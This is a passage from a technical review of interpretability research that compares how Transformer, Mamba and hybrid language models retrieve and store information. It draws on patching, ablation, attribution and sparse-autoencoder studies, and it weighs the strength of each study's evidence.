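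Ali and colleagues plotted example matrices from Transformer and Mamba models and found them similar, with links between distant tokens appearing in the deeper layers. The plots are weak evidence because the matrices were processed differently. The Transformer matrices had a softmax applied to each row, while the Mamba plots show absolute values rescaled to a common range, which hides the signs. Two matrices that look alike after this processing may still differ in rank, which determines what the layer can retrieve.

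According to one formal result in the paper, a single Mamba channel can express every function that an attention head can, but not the reverse. The proof of the second half uses the example of counting how many ones have occurred in a row. A channel can do this by adding 1 at every one and resetting at every zero, but an attention head with one-number keys cannot. The first half is proved only for attention without the softmax, on the grounds that the softmax merely normalises. Sieber and colleagues' result contradicts that reasoning, because the exponential in the softmax makes the equivalent state infinite. The claim to rely on is the weaker one in an appendix to the 2025 version, that Mamba's recurrence is more expressive than linear attention and "not strictly less expressive" than softmax attention. This is compatible with the limits on recall in recurrent layers.

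### Whether attention weights explain anything

Rewriting a layer exactly as attention would not settle whether its weights explain the model's predictions, which researchers have long disputed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights often don't match other measures of which words matter, and that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. In a recent survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Singh also warns against treating visible weights as a faithful causal explanation.

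Both papers on implicit attention cite the objection and accept it. They reply that researchers have built many useful explanation methods for Transformers on attention matrices, and that the implicit matrices make the same methods available for recurrent models. The masking tests support this reply, though the best maps in those tests generally combined the weights with gradients rather than using the weights alone. But the reply defends the matrices only as inputs to other methods, and a researcher who wants to know why a layer produced an output needs more than that.

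One advantage of the implicit matrix over a plot of attention weights is that multiplying each weight by its input gives contributions that add up exactly to the channel's output. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) tested how useful such exact accounting is on VMamba, another image classifier. Their method takes the difference in a class's score between an image and a reference image and divides it among the parts of the network. Unlike MambaLRP or a fixed implicit matrix, it also assigns credit to the step sizes and to the vectors that control reading and writing. The total credit for these step sizes and vectors was negative in 9 of the 14 blocks, so the way the image changed them worked against the predicted class, an effect that a method holding them constant cannot detect.

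Including them improved the maps only slightly. On a test that replaced pixels with the average colour, the maps for the smaller VMamba scored 4.16, against 3.88 with MambaLRP. When the test blurred the pixels instead, the two methods were nearly level. The rule for dividing credit mattered more. When credit was passed back through the decay at its value for the reference image, instead of halfway between the two images, the total was still exact, but the rank correlation between the two rules' maps was only 0.54.

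Kakati and Puhan then reset one mechanism at a time to its reference value and compared the change in the class score with the credit that the mechanism had received. If credit predicted the effect of an intervention, the rank correlation would be close to 1. It was 0.29 for the content written to the state, −0.09 for the step sizes and reading and writing vectors together, and −0.11 for what the state carried forward. The credits therefore predicted the effects of changing the model poorly, even though they added up almost exactly to the correct total. VMamba has a state of one number per channel and no output gate, so language models may give different figures.

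## Do architectures with similar accuracy solve a task in the same way?

Two models can answer the same questions equally well but store the relevant information in different layers and at different tokens. So a researcher who looks for a mechanism where Transformers have it may find nothing in a recurrent model that does the task almost perfectly. The clearest evidence comes from small models trained on artificial tasks, because researchers know exactly which earlier tokens the correct answer depends on.

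### Associative recall

In associative recall, a model reads pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must give its value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small two-layer models on lists of 32 pairs, using 8,192 different symbols. Every pairing was equally likely, so a model could not do well by memorising common ones. The seven designs they compared included attention, Mamba, DeltaNet (Gated DeltaNet without the decay gate) and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

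With vectors of 256 numbers (width 256), attention gave the right answer an average probability of 100%, Based 98.5%, Mamba 90.3% and DeltaNet 84.8%. Hyena, a convolutional design, reached only 29.9%, and the remaining two stayed below 10%. These results are for the best learning rate in each case. DeltaNet's exact score means little because its results were erratic, with 85.3% at width 64 and 55.5% at width 128. In a similar comparison, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports 97.8% accuracy for Mamba and 100% for a Transformer, although Mamba needed 2.5 times as many passes through the training data.

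### Corrupting a key and restoring it

To find out how the models did it, Arora and colleagues used the same form of activation patching as Sharma and colleagues. They corrupted the one key that mattered, for instance by changing the list to "A 2 X 3 F 9 D 1 C", which removes the information that C goes with 3. They then restored the original vector at a single token, at the point where it enters the second layer. If the right answer comes back, that token held the missing information by then. There are three tokens to try:

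- If restoring the key works, the first layer has not yet moved the information, and the second layer does the whole lookup.
- If restoring the value works, the first layer has recorded at "3" that the previous token was C. This is the first step of induction.
- If restoring the query (the final C) works, the first layer has already found the answer and brought it to the end of the list. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.

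The results at width 256 separate the designs cleanly. Each number is the probability of the right answer, in percent.

| Model | Original list | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
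| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

In every row, one token restores practically the whole score and the other two restore none of it. Attention and Based use induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena have the answer at the query after one layer. The layer that does the lookup can vary, though. In the best Mamba model at width 32, the score recovered at the key instead, so the second layer did it.

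Results from single-layer models confirm this reading. One-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, slightly above the two-layer version's 91.25%, whereas one-layer attention failed. A single attention layer can match the final C to the earlier C, but the key and value at the earlier C are computed only from the vector for C, which contains no information about the 3 that follows. Attention needs an earlier layer to combine C and 3, and that layer has to identify the preceding token. Without position information, the two-layer attention model's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%.

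### Two steps inside one Mamba layer

Restoring vectors between layers cannot separate the effects of Mamba's short convolution from those of its recurrence. Arora and colleagues first varied the convolution. Mamba learned associative recall when the filter covered two or more tokens, but failed completely when it covered only the current token or when there was no convolution. Based also failed when they replaced its short convolution with one as long as the text.

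They then repeated the corruption test inside the layer, restoring the output of the convolution instead of the input to the second layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the information about the key appeared at the next key, one token after the value. In the example, that is the position of F, where a four-token filter covers 2, C, 3 and F. The layer can therefore write C and 3 to the state together, and the recurrence can return 3 when C appears again. The tenth model combined the key and value at the value's position, as a Transformer does, but in its second layer.

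Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, with the convolution associating each key with its value and the recurrence retrieving the association. Mamba does not meet a strict definition of induction, which requires the key's identity to be stored at the value token. But where the association is stored is probably not essential to the mechanism. Mamba models with a two-token filter also learned the task, and they must join the pair at the value because the filter cannot reach from F back to C.

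The shift by one token also occurs in Mamba models trained on ordinary text. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced induction in a Mamba with 130 million parameters, using a form of patching in which a changed value can affect the output only along chosen routes. When a token A that was earlier followed by B appeared again, the recurrent state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. The information entered that state at the token after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. This matches Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a larger Mamba stores names one token late. Since the same shift appears in artificial lists, repeated phrases and sentences about people, it is more likely to come from the Mamba layer than from any one task.

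Arora and colleagues ran the test inside the layer only on Mamba, so we don't yet know whether a convolution or the delta rule joins the key to the value in DeltaNet. The answer matters for models such as Qwen3.5, whose Gated DeltaNet layers also contain a short convolution.

Theory helps explain why attention needs two layers here and Mamba only one. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) studied models learning a linear rule from inputs and outputs that may be at different positions. They measured the error a model accumulates beyond that of the best possible predictor. If position determines which input belongs to which output, a single linear attention layer cannot pair them, however wide it is or however far back it attends, so attention needs more depth. A state-space layer can pair them with its convolution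 and accumulate the results in its recurrence, achieving the same rate of error with less memory.

The advantage reverses when the model has to find the relevant input by its content. A state-space model with sigmoid gates then needs exponentially more width than softmax attention for the same rate of error. Associative recall involves both problems, since the model pairs neighbours by position and later finds a key by content. Mamba's convolution suits the pairing step, and Mamba's remaining errors may come from finding the key.

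### Keys and values at varying distances

A fixed filter can join keys and values in associative recall because they are always next to each other, but in ordinary text they often are not. To identify who ate the chicken in "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a model has to connect "John" with "chicken", and the number of words between them could easily be different in another sentence.

Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates each text by expanding symbols into longer strings, and the last token a rule produces is the parent of the other tokens from that rule. Suppose one rule turns X into "a Y d" and another turns Y into "b c", so that X expands into the text "a b c d". The parent of b is c, right next to it, but the parent of a is d, three tokens away. The model reads the text followed by a repeat of one of its tokens, and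 must output that token's parent.

Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task at every width. The mechanisms were mostly the same as before, though less cleanly separated. Attention and Based recovered when the researchers restored the value, and so did BaseConv, a purely convolutional design that had failed at associative recall. The other designs recovered when the researchers restored the key or the query. Corrupting the key did less damage than before because the grammar makes some parents more likely than others, so a model can guess.

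With its convolutions removed, Mamba at width 256 still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based, but its score now recovered at the value. The recurrence in the first layer now carried the key's identity to the value, and the second layer did the lookup, as in a Transformer. Mamba can therefore learn two-layer induction, but when a convolution is available, training usually finds the one-layer version. It is less clear why Mamba did not use two layers in associative recall. The tasks differ in the distance between key and value, but the second task also uses only 20 symbols instead of 8,192, so a layer has far fewer keys to tell apart.

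Two-layer induction did not consistently generalise better than direct retrieval either. Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible question-answer pairs from training and tested the models on those pairs. At width 256, attention's accuracy dropped from 95.6% on familiar pairs to 68.1% on new ones. H3, an older state-space design that retrieves directly, generalised almost as well as attention despite scoring lower on familiar pairs, while BaseConv hardly generalised at all.

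### When the convolution causes the failure

The convolution that lets Mamba recall pairs can also prevent it from matching sequences in a different order. Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025), gave models five arrangements of the same three numbers, then one of the five in reverse, and asked for the position of the original. They put enough unrelated tokens before the reversed sequence that the convolution could not cover both it and the originals. Mamba learned the training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, while a Transformer solved the task.

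A convolution can make it harder for the recurrence that follows to treat two orderings of the same numbers alike. Suppose a filter adds the current number to half of the previous one. At the end of the sequence 10, 20 it gives 20 + 5 = 25, and at the end of 20, 10 it gives 10 + 10 = 20. The recurrence receives only these sums, so it has to learn to treat 25 and 20 as equivalent. If both weights were 1, both sequences would give 30. But trained filters seldom have equal weights, and Chen and colleagues found that the weights for different positions remained largely unrelated throughout training.

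They then gave the recurrence a direct connection to the unconvolved input, and Mamba solved the task. They conclude that the limitation is in the convolution, not the state-space module. But the repaired model also received position information, which on its own had changed how Mamba solved another of their tasks. The repair shows that the recurrence can do the matching if it gets suitable inputs, but the position information may have contributed to the success.

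That other task gives more direct evidence of what the convolution does. The tokens 1 to 4 each stood for an operation, and two in a row meant applying both operations to the preceding number. In training, "34" had an exceptional meaning and "43" never appeared. A model could answer "43" by combining the two operations as usual, or by giving it the same exceptional meaning as "34". Mamba nearly always combined the operations.

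Chen and colleagues cut the recurrence's links from the number and the two operation tokens to later tokens, and the answers hardly changed. When they replaced the convolution's outputs at later tokens with those from a "43" text, nearly every pair of operations produced the "43" answer. The convolution alone was therefore carrying the information. With all its convolution filter weights set to 1, Mamba tended to give the mirror-image answer. Adding a convolution before the attention in a Transformer made the model more likely to combine the operations.

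This last result is the most useful for studying hybrids because it shows that a convolution can change which solution attention learns. But the models were small, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether large models that combine Mamba with attention have the same bias.

### Function vectors in hybrids

Pretrained language models are harder to compare because they differ in training data as well as in design. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, examined six models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each: two Transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids. The hybrids were Hymba, which runs attention and Mamba in parallel, and Zamba2, which places attention layers between Mamba-2 layers. The models had to infer a task, such as naming a country's capital, from examples in the prompt.

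For each head, the researchers averaged the output at the last token over many prompts for the same task to get the head's function vector. They inserted this vector while the model read a prompt with scrambled examples, and ranked the heads by how much the score of the right answer rose. They then tested the top heads with steering and ablation. For steering, they added the heads' function vectors while the model read a prompt without examples, to see whether it would do the task. For ablation, they replaced the heads' outputs with an average over many tasks.

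On tasks that draw on knowledge stored in the weights, steering clearly improved the performance of the Transformers, Mamba and the hybrids. In both hybrids, most of the improvement came from attention heads. Steering hardly affected Mamba-2, yet ablating its top heads did about as much damage as in the other models. Its heads evidently matter for these tasks, but adding their average output does not indicate which task to do. Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that Mamba-2 uses some other mechanism, perhaps because each of its many heads is too small to represent a whole task.

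These comparisons are complicated because a head is not the same unit in every model. The original Mamba has no separate heads, so the researchers treated each layer as one head. This left so few heads that the top 2% contained none. Each Mamba-2 layer in Zamba2 has 64 heads. Inserting a function vector therefore replaces a whole layer's output in Mamba but only a small part of it in Mamba-2, so single heads in Mamba-2 have smaller effects and their ranking is less reliable. The researchers steered the same percentage of heads in each model, which compensates for the difference in number but not for errors in the ranking.

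Head counts also affect how strong the evidence from hybrids is. Each of Hymba's 32 layers has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head, so 96% of its heads are attention heads, and even a random selection would be almost all attention. Zamba2 has 192 attention heads and 2,368 Mamba-2 heads, so only 7.5% are attention heads. Finding function vectors concentrated in attention is therefore much stronger evidence in Zamba2. Attention also dominated when the researchers steered every head in a layer at once, which doesn't require ranking heads. In Hymba, steering both paths worked better than steering attention alone, so the Mamba path contributed too.

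Function vectors explained less when the models had to interpret a passage in the prompt, such as to classify its sentiment. The effects of steering fluctuated, the most effective heads were mostly different, and steering the recurrent heads lowered both hybrids' scores. A difference between architectures on one kind of task may therefore not hold on another.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Other evidence from pretrained models suggests that attention and recurrent layers retrieve information in much the same way. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where the model names the letter of the right option. They found a two-step mechanism. First, a gather head condenses each option into its last token, usually a line break. Then, in a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt compares these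 summaries and retrieves information from the right one.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, two attention heads were enough to find the letter of the right answer. Bick and colleagues removed every layer after the second head's layer and all the other heads in the last two remaining layers, and the model still scored 66%. With either of the two heads removed, it scored about 25%, no better than guessing. Its score on tests of factual knowledge stayed at 39% throughout, so the two heads do not supply the knowledge.

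They then looked for the same mechanism in Falcon-Mamba-7B and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model. They again cut each model down to a few suspected heads, restricting gather heads to tokens within an option and aggregate heads to the summaries. The restricted models kept their accuracy on MMLU. Falcon-Mamba is the better evidence of what recurrent layers learn by themselves. Llamba provides little, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's.

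The recurrent versions work less well. Their weights spread to neighbouring tokens instead of picking out single summaries, and the models need more heads. One aggregate head gave the reduced Llama 98% of its full MMLU score, while Llamba needed two heads to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to reach 86%. Bick and colleagues also trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the matching Llama layer. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU, and restoring one original attention head raised this to 44%. Hybrids seem to rely on attention for the aggregate step, since disabling nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B cut its score from 64.3% to 34.9%.

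At first, these findings seemed to contradict those on associative recall. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models, since they studied large models trained on text, while Arora and colleagues trained models of up to three layers on artificial data. The discovery of a two-step process inside Mamba's layer has since removed much of the conflict. The remaining difference is mostly in the level of description. Gather-and-aggregate describes an algorithm that condenses each segment and then selects a summary. The test on associative recall shows which component carries out each step, and at which token. Two models can follow the same steps but use different components and carry out the steps at different tokens.

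### Comparing features

Sparse autoencoders allow a third kind of comparison, between the features in two models' residual streams. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of the 130-million-parameter Mamba and of Pythia-160M, a Transformer trained on the same text, split into the same tokens. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

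The average correlation between matched Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. For comparison, it was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starting points, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the random seed did. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, with layer 6 of Pythia's 12 corresponding roughly to layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

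The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark, which any model of English is likely to need. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between the two Pythias, so the lower scores alone are not evidence of a difference between attention and recurrence.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) later made a much stronger claim on weaker evidence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, they report that 99.98% of the features in the same Mamba model align with features in Pythia-70M. Their score for a pair of features is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted a pair as aligned if it scored above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing that all the scores lay between 0.23 and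 0.41. Even for the best pair, more than half of the tokens that activated either feature activated only one of them.

They also had no baseline of unrelated pairs, which they acknowledge. Two independent features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score 0.38 by chance. Most autoencoder features are active far less often, but we can't interpret a score of 0.38 without a baseline or activation rates. The 99.98% figure should not be used as evidence in this debate.

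Mohan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they compared Mamba with a Transformer, activation similarity was 0.78, but functional similarity was only 0.23, and just 5% of features transferred from one architecture to the other. The two kinds of result are compatible because features can be active on the same tokens and still affect the output differently.

Crosscoders could make such comparisons more direct. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to represent both models' activations with one shared set of features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses them to compare models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3. All four models use only attention to mix tokens, so the paper does not test the method on recurrent models.

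Feature comparisons show what a model represents at a token, while patching and ablation can show how the information got there. These methods can give different answers about whether two models work the same way. Pythia and Mamba have closely matching features, but for induction Mamba combines a pair of tokens one position later than a Transformer does, and it uses a convolution instead of an attention head.

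## What do attention and recurrent layers each contribute in a trained hybrid?

A trained hybrid has both attention and recurrent memory, so researchers can switch off either one in the same model and measure what the model loses. Four groups have done this, using methods that range from silencing attention heads to cutting off one memory at a single point in the text. Broadly, they found that attention retrieves exact items from earlier text, while recurrent layers do more to predict ordinary prose and retain instructions such as which language to answer in. But the two kinds of layer cooperate more than some of these researchers conclude, and which one looks more important depends on the test.

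### Silencing attention heads

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, studied three hybrids: RecurrentGemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the much larger Jamba-Mini-1.6. They hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco among unrelated essays and asked each model to find it. They used the same sentence in all 100 prompts, but varied its position and the length of the text, up to 4,096 tokens.

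To decide which heads to silence, they calculated the entropy of each head's attention weights:

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and a head that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits. Michalak and Abreu kept the heads with the lowest entropy, assuming that focused heads carry more specific information.

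With every attention head turned off, all three models scored zero. Jamba still found the sentence almost every time with 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15%. This threshold is approximate, because the paper also reports that Jamba's accuracy declines below 27 heads, and it puts the final collapse at six heads in one place and four in another. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt did not help when few or no heads were left. Repetition can help purely recurrent models, because they have already processed the question when they read the text a second time.

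Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. Their experiment shows that attention is necessary, but to show that recurrent layers contribute nothing, they would also have had to disable those layers and find that retrieval still worked. One of their results suggests that it might not. When they switched off all attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while it read the prompt, then switched it back on while the model answered, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 68.8%. The low starting score makes the increase hard to interpret, but the prompt's cached keys and values, which attention later used, must have come from a residual stream to which only recurrent and feed-forward layers had contributed.

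They also tested whether attention does anything besides retrieval. On the MMLU exam, Jamba scored six points lower with five heads per layer than with all of them, and about 42 points lower with none. Bick and colleagues' results suggest that such a drop comes from losing the heads that fetch the answer's letter, rather than from losing knowledge. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks such as judging sentiment, Jamba lost 9.1 points with five heads but 6.6 with none, so low entropy is probably a poor guide to which heads are useful, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) finds retrieval heads more directly, by removing heads one at a time and measuring how much performance drops.

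### Removing a whole pathway

Borobia and colleagues removed all the attention or all the recurrent layers from two small hybrids, the sequential Qwen3.5-0.8B and the parallel Falcon-H1-0.5B. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy on MMLU and HellaSwag.

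| Model | Removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | nothing | 48.9% | 51.6% | 7.6 |
| | recurrent layers | 25.0% | 26.8% | 268,337 |
| | attention layers | 21.4% | 34.1% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | nothing | 56.8% | 51.2% | 5.6 |
| | recurrent paths | 22.4% | 26.5% | 295 |
| | attention paths | 22.8% | 36.9% | 17.7 |

A perplexity of 268,337 is equivalent to choosing uniformly among 268,337 tokens, so Qwen has almost no ability to model language without its recurrent layers.

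Removing a quarter or three quarters of any model's layers makes it worse, so Borobia and colleagues also removed the same number of layers at random for comparison. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen scored 20.2% without its 18 recurrent layers and 19.9% without 18 random ones. It scored 21.0% without its 6 attention layers and 20.6% without 6 random ones. These averages can't show what either kind of layer does, because a model already scoring at chance cannot score much lower.

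Perplexity is the better measure here because it can keep rising. Removing 6 random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, compared with 625 for removing the 6 attention layers. Borobia and colleagues suggest that removing one kind of component can be less damaging than removing arbitrary layers, though they advise caution because the random trials varied so much. Almost all of the random-layer average comes from one of the five trials, which happened to remove the model's first layer and reached a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, below the 625 for attention. When the first layer is kept, removing attention layers may therefore do more damage than removing random ones, but four trials are too few to be sure.

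The first layer also complicates the comparison between recurrence and attention. In Qwen3.5 this layer is recurrent, so it is removed in the test that removes all recurrent layers but not in the one that removes all attention layers. Removing it along with five others gave a perplexity of 204,370, not far below the 268,337 from removing all 18 recurrent layers. Much of the gap between 268,337 and the 625 from removing all attention layers could therefore come from this one layer.

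Other evidence suggests that a layer's position can matter more than its type. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small hybrids on the same data with the layers in different orders. Removing whichever layer type came first in each block, Mamba or sliding-window attention, did the most damage. In parallel hybrids, using a simple average in place of the learned layer that merges the two paths did more harm than removing either path.

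A further complication is that skipping a layer in Qwen also removes its feed-forward network. Skipping the recurrent layers therefore removes 18 of the 24 feed-forward networks, while skipping the attention layers removes only 6. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) measured this effect in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, using the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B, which are all recurrent. Removing the three layers completely raised perplexity from 10.6 to about 60,000, while switching off only their token mixers raised it to 1,059.

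Falcon-H1 allows a fairer comparison because each block has both a recurrent path and an attention path, so neither comes first, and the feed-forward networks keep working whichever path is removed. Removing the recurrent paths multiplied perplexity by 53, and removing the attention paths multiplied it by 3.2. The recurrent paths seem to matter more for predicting ordinary text, but by much less than the Qwen figures suggest.

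Even in Falcon-H1, the ranking depends on the task and the depth. Removing attention from only the middle third of the blocks reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 40% to zero, while removing the recurrent paths from the same blocks reduced it to 28%. Each condition was tested on only 50 questions, but the difference of 14 correct answers between the two removals is unlikely to be chance.

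### Keeping or swapping the two memories

Removing a layer eliminates everything it does, including its processing of the current sentence. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) left every layer running and changed only the model's stored memory of earlier text. After the model processed a context as usual, they kept its KV cache and emptied its recurrent state, or the reverse, before giving it a question. They counted the last few inputs stored by the short convolutions as part of the recurrent memory, so their results do not separate the effect of the convolutions from that of the recurrent state.

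The experiments used four simple tasks: looking up a word in a small dictionary, naming the item at a given position in a list, obeying an instruction to answer in a certain language, and speaking as a character such as a pirate. For the last task, another language model judged whether the answers fitted the character.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only | Falcon-H1-3B, both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
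|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| List position | 100% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Answer language | 97% | 1% | 70% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Character | 69% | 14% | 49% | 71% | 6% | 28% |

Exact lookup needed the KV cache, while the answer's style depended mostly on the recurrent state. Kimi Linear, Olmo Hybrid and Jamba2 showed the same pattern, but the larger Falcon-H1 models did not. With 34 billion parameters, Falcon-H1 adopted the character more often from the KV cache alone (33%) than from the recurrent state alone (18%). For answer language, the gap narrowed to 25% from the KV cache against 41% from the recurrent state.

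Emptying one memory puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and this could cause some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined memories from two ordinary texts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. They gave the model the KV cache from one text and the recurrent state from the other, then asked for a dictionary entry. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B always took the value from the text that supplied the KV cache and the language from the text that supplied the recurrent state. Falcon-H1-3B did so in 99% of cases, and the 34-billion-parameter version in about 72%. This is the strongest evidence in the four studies for a division of labour, because neither memory was empty and a single answer showed the influence of both.

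The recurrent state controls the answer language, even though the KV cache also contains the language instruction. With only its KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B answered ordinary questions in the requested language just 1% of the time, but when asked which language it was supposed to use, it gave the correct name in English 90% of the time. With only its recurrent state, it answered the same question with the name in the requested language, such as "Français", 95% of the time. These tests therefore show what each memory contributes to the answer, but each may store more than that.

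#### False recognition

Afendulev and colleagues used a test from psychology to find out what the recurrent state retains of a list. People who study words like "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream" often falsely remember seeing "sleep". The researchers gave the models such lists and asked whether "sleep" was among the words. For comparison, they asked about unrelated words that weren't on the list and about words that were. The table shows the share of "yes" answers.

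| Model | Memory kept | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | recurrent state | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| | KV cache | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | recurrent state | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| | KV cache | 5% | 1% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | recurrent state | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| | KV cache | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | recurrent state | 29% | 1% | 48% |
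| | KV cache | 29% | 20% | 100% |

With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B could distinguish related words from unrelated ones but could barely distinguish related words from those on the list. Some information about individual words must survive in the state, because every model except Falcon-H1-7B answered "yes" more often when the word was present. Afendulev and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the state preserves the general meaning of a list but not the identity of its words. The test is less informative for the other two models in the table. Falcon-H1-7B accepted more than half of the unrelated words with only its KV cache, and Qwen3.5-27B was equally likely to accept an absent related word with only its recurrent state as with only its KV cache.

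A second test used compound words. If a list contains "sunflower" and "moonlight", a model that retains only the parts might wrongly accept "sunlight" as a word from the list. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such words, compared with 18% when only the first part had occurred and 5% when only the second had. This fits the idea that the state retains the parts but not how they were paired. Qwen3.5-27B showed no such effect, accepting 52% when both parts had occurred, and 50% and 52% when only one had.

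#### A silent error

Anyone repeating these tests has to check that the saved recurrent state reaches the model. In many public implementations, a layer uses a restored state only if it processes one new token at a time. If it receives a whole question at once, it starts from an empty state without reporting an error. A researcher would then see the model fail with "only the recurrent state" and conclude that the state held nothing, even though the model never received it.

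Afendulev and colleagues check for this by comparing the model's outputs given the saved state with its outputs given an empty one. In one model the difference was exactly zero until they fed in the question one token at a time, when it rose to 12.1. This error is also unlikely to explain the zero scores on lookup, because the language scores in their main table show that the same models followed the language instruction from the recurrent state alone.

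### Blocking one pathway before the question

Lee and colleagues, in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, made a similar cut on more realistic tasks, using six question-answering datasets with an average context of 84,000 tokens. At the boundary between the context and the question, they either reset the recurrent state or stopped attention from reaching back to the context. Every layer still worked normally on each side of the boundary.

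Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions correctly with both pathways, 20.2% when only attention could reach the context, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. The last two figures add up to 25.3%, so at least 4.9 percentage points of the full score depended on having both pathways. Resetting a memory may disrupt the model and cause some of that loss, but the gap suggests that the pathways don't simply handle separate sets of questions.

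How much the model relied on each pathway also depended on the type of question. With attention alone, it kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appeared word for word in the context, and 46% on the others. It kept 60% when one piece of evidence was enough and 50% when it had to combine several. The recurrent pathway therefore seems to matter more when the model has to infer an answer or combine evidence, although removing it also reduced accuracy considerably on answers the model could have copied.

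Fine-tuning on similar questions raised the full score to 34.6% and the attention-only score to 25.0%, but left the recurrent-only score at 5.0%. Lee and colleagues then added a second training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + 0.25\, L_{\text{rec}}$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the same loss computed on an extra pass in which attention has no access to the context, so the model can reduce it only by carrying information in the recurrent state. Training used half as many steps to offset the compute for the extra pass.

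Accuracy with both pathways rose by 3.9 points to 38.5% in Qwen3.5-4B, and by 5.2 points to 36.2% in Nemotron-H-4B. Qwen's recurrent-only accuracy rose from 5.0% to 22.8%, while its attention-only accuracy fell from 25.0% to 23.7%. The improvement came mainly on long contexts, and on DROP, which has short passages, Qwen did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The opposite objective, which forces the model to rely on attention, raised overall accuracy by only 1.0 point in Qwen and 3.1 points in Nemotron-H.

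The method also helped models act as agents. In BabyAI, a simulated world where an agent finds and moves objects, it raised Qwen's success rate on one task from 46% to 73%.

A fairly light round of training more than quadrupled the recurrent-only score, from 5.1%, without changing the architecture. The original score therefore reflects how this model used its recurrent state rather than how much the state could carry.

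### Why the studies seem to disagree

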